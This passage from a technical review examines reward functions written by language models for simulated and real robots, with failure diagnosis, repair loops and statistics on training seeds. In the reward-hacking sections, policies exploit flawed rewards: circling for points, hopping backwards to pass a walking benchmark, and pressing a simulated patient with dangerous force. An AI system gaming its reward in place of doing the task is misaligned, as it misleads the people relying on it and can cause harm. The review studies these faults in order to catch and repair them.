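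On a real arm, the system pushed and grasped objects. In simulation, its planner could find fast, acrobatic movements that the real arm could not perform, so Yu and colleagues added a reward term for steady motion. As with the one-legged robot, a person had to supply a requirement that the simulation did not impose.

### Pen spinning

Eureka's most impressive movement is a simulated Shadow Hand spinning a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues defined the task as turning the pen through a fixed sequence of orientations as quickly and for as many cycles as possible. They combined Eureka with *curriculum learning*, in which a policy learns an easier task before a harder one.

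The hand first learned to turn the pen to random target orientations, using a reward function that Eureka had written. Ma and colleagues then continued training the same policy with the targets in the order they occur in a spin. The resulting policy completed many cycles in a row.

The policy from the first stage did not complete a single cycle without further training, and neither did a policy trained on the spin from scratch with Eureka's reward. Neither general skill at turning a pen nor the generated reward was therefore enough on its own. Training from scratch may have failed because an untrained hand drops the pen before it reaches the first few targets, so it rarely gets to practise the rest of the sequence.

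People contributed a good deal to the pen-spinning result. They split the trick into a series of orientations and decided that random turning should come first. The reward function then mainly had to compare the pen's current orientation with the next target, much as in the standard Shadow Hand task, so the language model did not have to work out how a spin unfolds over time.

Ma and colleagues describe pen spinning as a task that manual reward engineering could not previously solve. Their experiment doesn't test this, because all three policies used Eureka's rewards. A fairer test would train a policy with an expert-written reward in the same two stages. The curriculum may explain most of the success, and a good human reward might also have worked. The experiment does show that a policy can learn a very difficult movement from generated reward code when people choose a suitable sequence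 of training tasks.

### From simulated physics to a real robot

The pen spinning was done entirely in simulation. Moving a policy to hardware is difficult because a simulator's friction, masses and motors never match the real ones exactly. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, varying these quantities between training runs so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The policy fails on the real robot if the range is too narrow, and may become overcautious or learn nothing if it is too wide. Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand.

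*DrEureka* (2024), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, uses a language model both to write the reward function and to choose how much to randomise the simulation's physics. The model, instructed to keep the movement safe, first writes a reward function, and the system trains an initial policy on it. The system then changes one physical quantity at a time to find how far it can go before that policy stops working. The language model uses these limits to choose the randomisation ranges, and the system trains a final policy across them. The best-known result is a real quadruped robot that balances and walks on a yoga ball.

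The middle step matters because a language model cannot directly determine how much friction a particular policy can tolerate. Tests in the simulator provide that information, much as Eureka's reward reflection provides numbers that the model could not have predicted. The yoga ball is also a good test of the approach because a soft, bouncing ball is hard to simulate accurately.

### What the behaviours have in common

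All of these behaviours can be described in quantities the simulator already calculates: torso height for lying down, a compass heading for facing the sunrise, and a list of orientations for a pen spin. The language model has to choose the right quantities and combine them.

Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a request that is hard to put into words for their system. A simulator has no variable for grace, so a model could use smooth joint movements or low impact forces as substitutes, but somebody would have to decide whether the result was graceful. The same is true of a "natural" or "playful" walk. Yu and colleagues suggest letting users show the system a video of what they want.

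The code may also have no variable for the quantity that matters most. The Hopper's observations include the torso's angle and the speed of each joint, but not the rotation speed of the whole body, which Kang and colleagues found to be the right quantity to reward on their robot. A program would have to calculate it from the mass, position and velocity of every part. GPT-4's two flip functions use only quantities the code already provides.

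The language model does not always use a suitable variable, even one with an obvious name. The torso's angle was available for the Hopper, as the Front Flip function shows, but the Back Flip function did not use it.

On a real robot, some of the variables are unavailable until someone builds a way to measure them. To move their cube-stacking policy to a real arm, Xie and colleagues needed a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were. Yu and colleagues fitted boxes around objects in camera data for the same purpose. Both teams handled rigid objects on a table. A reward for folding a towel neatly would need a measure of the towel's shape, which is hard to obtain from a camera.

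## High reward without the requested behaviour

A policy can earn a high reward and still not do what the person asked. The behaviour can go astray at three points between the request and the finished policy:

- The sentence leaves something open, and the policy ends up doing a version of the task that the person did not want.
- The code misstates the sentence, as Text2Reward's Back Flip function did by leaving out rotation.
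- Training exploits code that looked right, because some unintended behaviour earns more than the task does.

Each gap needs a different remedy. If the sentence is incomplete, the person has to say more, since the code cannot contain a preference nobody has expressed. A careful reader can often spot misstated code before training starts. Exploits are harder to foresee because the reader would have to think of the behaviour that training will produce.

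### When the sentence leaves something open

The instruction "Control the Ant to lie down" does not specify which way up the Ant should be, and neither does GPT-4's reward function, so the Ant gets as much reward on its back as on its belly. Xie and colleagues describe a user who watched the trained Ant and commented, "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up." Read literally, the comment contradicts itself, because a torso with its top down has its bottom up, but GPT-4 rewrote the code and the new policy satisfied the user. This single demonstration shows that a comment can resolve such an ambiguity, but not how often one comment is enough.

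Leaving a detail out of a request can lead to damage. Xie and colleagues describe a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Either method opens the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot.

People also leave out things they take for granted, such as that a walking robot should move in a way its real motors can manage. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports tests of this on a real quadruped, the Unitree Go1. The reward that Eureka found in simulation, with no safety instruction and no variation in the simulated physics, led to a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second on the real robot. DrEureka's prompt asked for safe movement, and its reward led to a speed of 1.21 metres per second without varied physics and 1.83 with it. A human-designed policy reached 1.32.

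### When the code misstates the sentence

Code can run without errors and still describe the wrong task. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to write complete training environments for simulated robots, including the observations, the reward and the rules for ending a run. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, made ten attempts at each of three harder tasks: walking with the Ant, walking with the Humanoid, and lifting an object. The code ran in 27 of the 30 attempts, but no attempt produced a policy that did the task. With Codex, using GPT-5.2, the code ran in 19 attempts and five policies succeeded.

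Some of the failed Ant environments mixed up two ways of measuring velocity. The policy observed its velocity relative to its own body, while the reward was for progress in a fixed direction in the world, and nothing specified how to convert between the two. If the code treats them as the same, an Ant that has turned around gets full reward for running the wrong way.

Another Ant reward, written by Claude Code, had the form

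R = 2vhu + 0.8u + 0.5h + 0.4z − penalties

Here v is forward speed, u is how upright the torso is, h is how well the Ant faces forward, and z is a score for torso height. If u, h and z run from 0 to 1, an Ant that stands still in a perfect pose earns 1.7 per step. One that staggers forward at 0.5 metres per second, with u and h at 0.5, earns 1.3, of which 0.25 is for speed and 1.05 for pose. A clumsy first attempt at walking, the requested behaviour, therefore earns less than standing still. Je-Gal and colleagues diagnosed this fault by reading the code, so other faults may have contributed to the failure.

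Requests for a particular style of movement are especially easy to misstate. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a quadruped that should trot, which requires moving diagonal pairs of legs together. It could earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. They compared several systems on requested gaits, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write all the reward code. Their own system, ROOT, also has a second model watch videos of each policy and describe what is wrong. The scores below are percentages calculated mainly from when the feet touch the ground. The formula differs between gaits, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

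| Robot and requested gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, trot | 79.6 | 78.1 | 86.8 |
| Quadruped, pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| Quadruped, canter | 0.8 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant, sideways crab crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 47.7 |
| Ant, spider-like creep | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.5 |

All three systems handled the trot and the pace, but Eureka scored close to zero on the other gaits. Its policies may have earned a high reward for the wrong movement, or training may have failed.

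The difficulty remains with a stronger model. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra revise rewards as Eureka does on 19 tasks, including stylised movements. Viewers rated the results 2.10 on average, compared with 3.60 when the model instead wrote a reference motion for the robot to copy, and 3.97 when it could revise both the motion and the reward after training. A reference motion specifies the pose at every moment, which a handful of reward terms rarely do.

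### Circling for points

People wrote exploitable rewards before language models did. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they rewarded the agent with the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

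DeepMind (2020) explains this as reward shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In the MiniGrid task DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function added 0.02 for every forward step, apparently to encourage exploration. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

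Circling can yield more discounted reward than reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and takes 50 steps, half of them forward. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth about 0.6 at the start of the episode and the forward steps add about 0.4, for a total of 1.0. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives no further reward. An agent that circles, turning on every fourth step, averages 0.015 per step, so its discounted total over a long episode approaches 0.015/(1 − 0.99) = 1.5.

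Under these assumptions, circling is the better policy whenever the bonus is above about 0.011 per forward step. It is also easier to discover, because it earns reward from the first step, while the goal earns nothing until the agent completes the whole sequence by chance.

### Diagnosing and repairing the code

Wang and colleagues treat bad reward code as something to debug. They read through generated functions and identified three types of failure:

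- *Reward flooding* means that small rewards at every step add up and swamp the reward for finishing. The circling agent is an example.
- A *misread interface* means that the code uses the environment wrongly. For example, it may treat MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions, when 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward".
- *Weak shaping* means that the bonuses are too small to guide learning. This was rare, and hard to tell apart from training that had failed for other reasons.

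Reward flooding encourages the agent to exploit the reward function. If the language model gets the environment's interface wrong, its code won't match the sentence describing the behaviour. In both cases, the agent can earn a high reward without doing what was requested. Weak shaping usually leaves the agent with a low reward as well as the wrong behaviour.

Their repair loop works as follows:

1. Haiku writes a reward function, and the system checks that it runs.
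2. PPO trains a policy on it for 500 episodes, as a short trial.
3. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, automatic rules look for signs of failure. Haiku receives its code, the trial results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times.
5. PPO trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

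One rule flags reward hacking (high reward without completing the task) when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. Another flags weak shaping when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. A third flags stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode trial. No rule detects a misread interface. These warnings name a suspected fault, whereas Eureka's reflection reports numbers for each reward term.

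The table gives average success rates in percent over ten seeds. "No shaping" means training on MiniGrid's own sparse reward.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After repair | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
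| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The loop brought large gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. On the last three tasks, the first drafts did worse than no shaping, and repair fully recovered the loss only on DoorKey-5×5. Even the hand-written reward hurt performance in FourRooms, perhaps because the agent only has to find a goal, with no key or door to reward along the way. On three harder tasks, every method stayed below 8%.

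### How much the diagnoses contribute

The repaired functions came with extra training episodes as well as diagnoses, and Haiku saw the fixed list of common mistakes only when it revised its first drafts. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effects of these differences.

Extra training explains little of the gap between first drafts and repaired code on DoorKey-8×8, where first drafts given the same total number of episodes reached 57.9%. On KeyCorridor, extra training raised first drafts from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing over two-fifths of the gap.

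The fixed list matters more. In one control, Haiku received only the trial results and a request to improve the code. In another, it also received the list of common mistakes, but no warnings about its own function.

| What Haiku received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Results and fixed list | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Results, fixed list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

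The list accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the top and bottom rows on DoorKey-8×8, and almost four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The effect of the warnings is uncertain. On DoorKey-8×8, one seed scored 1% without them and 100% with them. Averaged over ten seeds, that seed contributes 9.9 of the 10 points separating the last two rows.

An example from Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Haiku's first function for one DoorKey-8×8 run gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step holding the key, and had a 29% success rate in its trial. The next two versions scored 67% and 78%, and the final one, which had dropped the holding bonus and penalised standing around, reached 99% after full training. All three trial scores are above the 20% and 10% limits, so presumably neither warning appeared. The results and the fixed list, which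 tells the model not to add per-step bonuses, were apparently enough for Haiku to correct the function.

If most of the benefit comes from a fixed list, the model could be given that list from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with a prompt that fully described MiniGrid's actions and observations and warned against all three types of failure. Each first draft and its repaired version shared this prompt and a training seed.

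| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft | DoorKey-8×8, repaired | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

With this prompt, all the first and final functions used valid fields and action numbers, so a complete description seems to prevent the more obvious misreadings of the interface. Haiku's first drafts also improved by about 21 points on each task compared with the basic prompt. Repair raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for six tests.

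That result is weaker evidence against repair than it sounds. Opus 5 improved on four KeyCorridor seeds and tied on the other six. The test uses every way of flipping the signs of the differences, so with four nonzero differences the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The correction multiplies this by six, giving 0.75, so the comparison could not have reached significance however large the four gains were. Repair may still help a model that starts from a good prompt, but ten seeds were too few to establish it.

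Searching without any diagnosis also worked well. In another control, Haiku wrote two functions and revised them using only the trial results. It had the full prompt and used no more model calls or episodes than the repair loop. The average success rate was 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the repair loop, though neither difference is statistically significant.

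### False alarms

The reward-hacking rule needs a valid test of success. Hopper and HalfCheetah (the two-legged runner) have none, and the environment reports every run as unsuccessful. A HalfCheetah with an average reward of about 2,000 therefore has a success rate of 0%, and the rule triggered a reward-hacking warning after every trial. Wang and colleagues report that Haiku responded by removing useful terms.

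The harm is hard to see in the final scores. HalfCheetah's average return was 2,040 after repair and 2,190 with first drafts, a small difference given the variation between seeds. Hopper scored 525 after repair and 485 with first drafts. Training Hopper on its standard reward for the same total number of episodes gave 882, so longer training helped far more than new reward code.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that compares the first and second halves of each trial and warns if the return falls or stagnates. The false alarms stopped, but the scores did not clearly improve. The original rule also gave false alarms on tasks that do have a success test, since an agent that is still learning can collect plenty of intermediate reward before it starts to finish the task. When Wang and colleagues removed that rule on KeyCorridor, the success rate rose from 71% to 100%, although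 this comparison used only three seeds.

A request such as leg waving also has no success test, so a high reward could come from a good wave or an exploit. A rule of this kind could not distinguish the two.

### When the test itself has a loophole

Tests that people write can also reward the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write and revise reward code, and two of the researchers watched a sample of the resulting policies. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward. The two researchers judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether training was the cause, the team hand-wrote two controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as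 the trained policies, so the problem was the benchmark's reward.

An unnoticed loophole can be dangerous. In Assistax, a simulation of robots that care for patients, one policy scored well at scratching an itch but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, points out that Eureka checks generated code against the task by ranking it by fitness, whereas some other systems check only that the code runs. This ranking is a safeguard, but it works only as well as the fitness function measures the task. If that function gives hopping backwards a high score for walking, the search will keep reward functions that produce hopping.

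### Checks before training

Training a policy takes far longer than reading or running a short program, so catching faults before training saves time. Je-Gal and colleagues have the model build the environment in a fixed order, starting with the task's parameters and objective and ending with the reward. The model rates its confidence at each stage. If the rating is low, another agent uses a checklist to look for problems such as inconsistent units and returns the work for correction. Work with a high rating skips this check, even if it contains a mistake. When Je-Gal and colleagues removed the check, fewer policies succeeded on the harder tasks, although the code still usually ran. The full system, using GPT-5.2, succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the Ant but only four of ten with the Humanoid.

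CARD, the system presented in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), tests a new reward function on recordings of earlier policies. The function passes if successful runs earn a higher return than failed ones. The test requires no new training, but it can catch a flawed function only if the recordings include the kind of failure that function rewards.

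The circling agent shows why. In the calculation above, a run that solves DoorKey-8×8 earns about 1.0. An untrained agent that picks among the seven actions at random moves forward on one step in seven, so it earns only about 0.3 from the forward bonus. If all the recorded failures are like this one, the faulty function passes the check. The check would reject it only if an earlier agent had already earned 1.5 by circling.

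A third approach limits what the model can write. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o divide a task into subtasks and write a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success

This is potential-based shaping added to a sparse reward, so even a badly written Φ cannot change which policy is best. On two hard manipulation tasks, policies trained this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while competing methods stayed below 15%. The policies also received a description of the current subtask, so the reward may not be the only reason they did better.

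The guarantee covers only the shaping reward. The best policy is still whichever one earns the success bonus, so an agent can exploit a loophole in the success test.

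## What random seeds change

Repeating an experiment without changing anything can give a very different result. Wang and colleagues showed this by accident when they switched off the rules in their repair loop one at a time. One rule flags stalled learning, but it never applies to trials as short as theirs, so switching it off changed nothing in the experiment. The success rate on the MiniGrid task KeyCorridor still fell from 71% to 18%. In another test, they gave the same inactive rule three different thresholds, with up to five seeds for each, and the average success rates were 100%, 53% and 69%.

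These swings are as large as many of the effects the study was designed to measure. The apparent gain from removing the reward-hacking rule came from the same three-seed test, so it could also be luck. Even the 86.7% that the full repair loop reached with ten seeds is uncertain. A rerun of the same loop on five of those seeds, with newly written reward code, reached 55.2%.

### Where chance enters

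Chance affects the result through the reward code the language model writes, the training seed, and the starting state of each rollout.

For the reward code and the training seed, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var[J] = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

J is the performance of a trained policy, such as its success rate, and f is the reward function. E[J | f] is the average performance over many training seeds with the reward function held fixed, and Var[J | f] is the variance over those seeds, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A subscript f on E or Var means that the average or variance is taken over all the reward functions the model might write.

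Suppose the model writes one of two functions with equal probability. Function A leads to a success rate of 90% or 70%, depending on the seed, and function B to 30% or 10%. Their averages, 80% and 20%, are each 30 points from the overall mean of 50%, so Var_f(E[J | f]) is 900. Each function's results are 10 points from its average, so E_f(Var[J | f]) is 100. The total variance is 1,000, and the choice of function accounts for 90% of it.

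The formula assumes that J is known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate J from a limited number of rollouts, which adds a term equal to the variance between rollouts divided by the number of rollouts. Running 100 rollouts makes this term small but does not change the other two.

How the variance splits between reward code and training also suggests where to spend effort. Rewriting the code or drawing more samples can help a lot if the code accounts for most of the variance, but if training does, a better reward function may be hard to tell from a lucky run.

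### Five reward functions by five seeds

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave each training seed its own reward function. The first drafts' standard deviation of 47 points on DoorKey-8×8 therefore includes variation from both the reward functions and the training seeds. The hand-written reward's standard deviation of zero reflects only the training seeds, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

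The researchers first tried to separate the two sources of variation by holding one fixed and varying the other. Ten reward functions trained with a single seed had a standard deviation of 47.5 points on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 0.3 for a single reward function trained with ten seeds. The weakness of this design is that the results depend on which function and which seed are held fixed. A function that nearly always works will show almost no variation between seeds, even if other functions would show plenty. On the continuous-control tasks, the supposed share of variance due to training was as high as 440%, although a true share cannot exceed 100%.

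They then ran a crossed experiment on four tasks. They trained five reward functions with each of five seeds, for 25 runs per task. The variance due to the reward function is

σ²_f = (MS_f − MS_res) / 5

MS_f is five times the variance of the five functions' average scores. Even equally good functions would have slightly different averages by chance, so the formula subtracts MS_res, the variation left over after accounting for the functions' and seeds' averages. The formula for the variance due to the seed has the same form. Negative estimates are set to zero.

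The table shows each source's share of the variance in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm that must reach a target.

| Task | Reward sample | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96.0 (66–100) | 0.0 (0–13) | 4.0 (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50.2 (0–90) | 0.0 (0–51) | 49.8 (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19.3 (0–70) | 23.4 (0–100) | 57.3 (0–86) |
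| Hopper | 7.3 (0–63) | 30.1 (0–81) | 62.6 (13–93) |

The residual is easy to mistake for measurement error. Much of it may be interaction, which means that a seed suits one reward function and not another. An invented example with two functions and two seeds shows the extreme case:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | 100% | 0% |
| Function B | 0% | 100% |

Both reward functions average 50%, and so do both seeds, so all the variance is residual. The crossed experiment had only one run for each pairing, so it cannot separate the interaction between function and seed from randomness that the seed does not control. Running each pairing twice would separate them.

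The "training seed" column therefore counts only a seed's shared effect on all five reward functions. In the two-part formula, the residual belongs with the training seed, because it varies even when the reward function stays the same. With the residual included, training accounts for about 93% of the variance on Hopper, 81% on Reacher, 50% on KeyCorridor and 4% on DoorKey-8×8.

The intervals are wide because the 25 runs cover only five reward functions and five seeds. Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly redrew five functions and five seeds from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the shares each time. Even with normally distributed data, the true variance could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 8 times a variance estimated from five values.

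DoorKey-8×8 is the only task where the data are enough to identify the main source with any confidence. The difference between DoorKey-8×8 and Hopper is also fairly well supported, since their intervals for the reward sample's share do not quite overlap. The numbers for KeyCorridor and Reacher are compatible with almost any ranking of the sources.

### Why 100 rollouts are not 100 seeds

A policy that succeeds in all 100 rollouts is very probably reliable from the starting states tested. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%.

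The same calculation gives a much weaker result for training runs. If each run succeeds with probability s, the chance that all five succeed is s⁵, which is 5% when s is about 55%. Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails nearly half the time.

| Training runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the share that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
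| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Extra rollouts cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose one training run in five produces a policy that always fails and the rest produce policies that always succeed. A researcher who trains one policy and watches 100 rollouts has an 80% chance of seeing no failures. If the researcher instead trains five policies and watches 20 rollouts of each, that chance falls to 33%.

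*Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari games, distinguishes the variability of one trained network's play from the variability between training seeds. It calls one trained network a "seeded model".

In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues averaged each learning curve for the manipulation tasks over five training seeds. The seeds probably shared one reward function per task, because the instructions in their code repository indicate that the training scripts load a saved reward file. If so, the shaded bands around the curves show how much training varies, but not how well a newly sampled function would do. Generated code matched or beat the expert's on 13 of 17 tasks, but that count could change with another set of samples.

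For the interactive Stack Cube experiment, the researchers used three samples of reward code, so those bands include variation in the code. Three samples are too few to estimate how often human comments fix a bad first draft.

Neither the paper nor the repository's instructions give the number of training seeds for the locomotion tasks, which include the Hopper's flips and the Ant's leg waving. The 100 rollouts per task could come from a single policy. If so, the Back Flip score of 100% would put that policy's failure rate below about 3%, but it would only show that at least 5% of training runs produce such a policy.

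### What five seeds can hide

Researchers commonly used only a few seeds long before language models wrote rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though both used the same algorithm and settings.

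That example shows what can happen with five seeds, but not how often. With a valid test, a random split would produce a p-value that small about once in 600 attempts. Either the split was unusual or the test did not suit the data.

Henderson and colleagues also criticised studies that reported only their best few runs or averaged fewer than five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper they had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Text2Reward's manipulation curves and Eureka's final scores are also based on five seeds.

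Results can also vary with the implementation of the training algorithm, which changing the seed does not test. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A reward function that works with one implementation might therefore fail with another.

Later work focused on how to summarise the runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty.

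The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms because one unusual run cannot decide the result, but it is less useful to someone who needs the robot to work. If two runs out of eight score 0 and the other six score 90, the ordinary mean is 67.5, but the interquartile mean is 90 because it leaves out both failed runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should report the spread of the runs as well. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 control tasks, with 100 seeds per task. About two-thirds of the resulting distributions failed a test for normality, and some had two peaks. On a task where a motor must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed, but the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include the failed runs' scores.

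A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if 30% of the runs keep failing. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. By this measure, PPO varied more than SAC, which matters here because most studies of generated rewards use PPO.

Percentiles need many runs. If 30% of runs fail, there is a 34% chance of seeing no failures with three seeds, 17% with five, and about 3% with ten. A study with only five runs can list all five scores instead.

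### Picking a winner

Chance also inflates the winning score in systems that search for reward functions, because they keep the candidate with the highest score. Suppose 16 reward functions are equally good, and luck in training adds normally distributed noise to each score. On average, the highest of the 16 scores is about 1.8 standard deviations above the true value. If every function really leads to an average speed of 5, with a standard deviation of 1, the winner will appear to reach about 6.8. New policies trained on it will average 5.

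| Number of equally good candidates | Average lead of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 2.4 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality and luck are both normally distributed and each candidate has its own training seed, the genuine fraction of the lead equals, on average, the share of the variance due to the reward sample. Using the point estimates from the crossed experiment, about 96% of the winner's lead would remain after retraining on DoorKey-8×8, but only about 7% on Hopper. These figures are rough because the variance shares are uncertain and the scores are not normally distributed, but they suggest why a search can be very effective on one task and mostly pick lucky training runs on another.

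Wang and colleagues tested simple selection. Haiku wrote three reward functions, the system gave each a short trial, and PPO then trained a new policy on the best one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | First draft | Best of three | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3 | 92.3 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2 | 60.1 | 86.7 |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

On DoorKey-8×8, first drafts mostly either worked or failed completely. If each has a 58.3% chance of working, at least one of three will work 93% of the time (1 − 0.417³), which is close to the observed result. Selection alone can therefore account for most of the improvement on that task. The repair loop had a higher average on KeyCorridor, but with ten seeds none of the differences between repair and selection was statistically significant.

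Eureka's search scores each candidate reward function on a single training run, so the winner of each round depends partly on luck. Ma and colleagues corrected for this by training five new policies on each final reward function. This works because luck in the original run does not carry over to new runs. They also kept the best of five searches. Retraining removes the luck in that choice only if they chose before seeing the new scores.

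Their scoring still has a smaller selection effect, because it uses each policy's best result from ten checkpoints. If a policy's fitness fluctuates around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the checkpoints are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 5.8. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and early ones usually score lower.

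The expert rewards had the same advantage, so much of the inflation should cancel in the comparison. Some will remain if training is more erratic with one reward than the other, since larger fluctuations produce higher peaks. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of rollouts and scoring it with another would avoid most of the problem.

### A good policy or a good reward?

Many studies leave unclear whether the search is meant to produce a policy or a reward function, and Cardenoso and Caarls designed their test of LEARN-Opt around that question. The reward function needs to work with other seeds if the user wants to reuse it, perhaps after changing the robot slightly, but not if they only want one fast robot.

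Every training run during their search used seed 42. Afterwards, they used each final reward function to train policies on seed 42 again and on four new seeds. They call the score on seed 42 *peak performance* and the average over the other four *generalisation performance*. They tested each policy in 128 simulated copies of the environment with random starting states, so luck in the rollouts should have little effect on the scores.

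The table compares the averages on seed 42 with those on new seeds for four of the tasks, both for LEARN-Opt and for the version that searched with human measures. Higher numbers are better except for the quadcopter, where lower is better.

| Task | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, seed 42 | LEARN-Opt, new seeds | Human measures, seed 42 | Human measures, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from goal | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
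| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 6.27 | 5.30 | 8.12 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.93 | 4.46 | 5.33 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

In all eight comparisons, the functions did better on seed 42, which was used in the search, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that LEARN-Opt's reward functions may overfit that seed. Interaction between reward functions and seeds would produce this pattern, because when every candidate trains on the same seed, the search favours functions that happen to suit it.

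They also report that Eureka often showed the opposite pattern. However, its averages were better on new seeds for three of the five tasks and worse for the quadcopter and the Humanoid.

The scores on seed 42 are a fair measure of the policy a user would get, but the original reward should also be judged by its best policy from a similar number of training runs. Its score is an average over the test seeds, while each search trained at least 40 policies and kept a good one. On the Ant, the original reward produced an average speed of 7.04, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If its scores are roughly normal, the best of 40 training runs would average about 8.6, compared with 8.12 from the search with human measures. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only four seeds. Still, a user who just wants a fast Ant might do as well by training with the existing reward 40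 times and keeping the best policy.

The best-of-ten results on new seeds have a selection problem too. Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best function by its average on the four new seeds, which the search had not used, and then reported that same average. Testing the chosen function on further seeds would show how much of its advantage was luck.

### A reporting protocol

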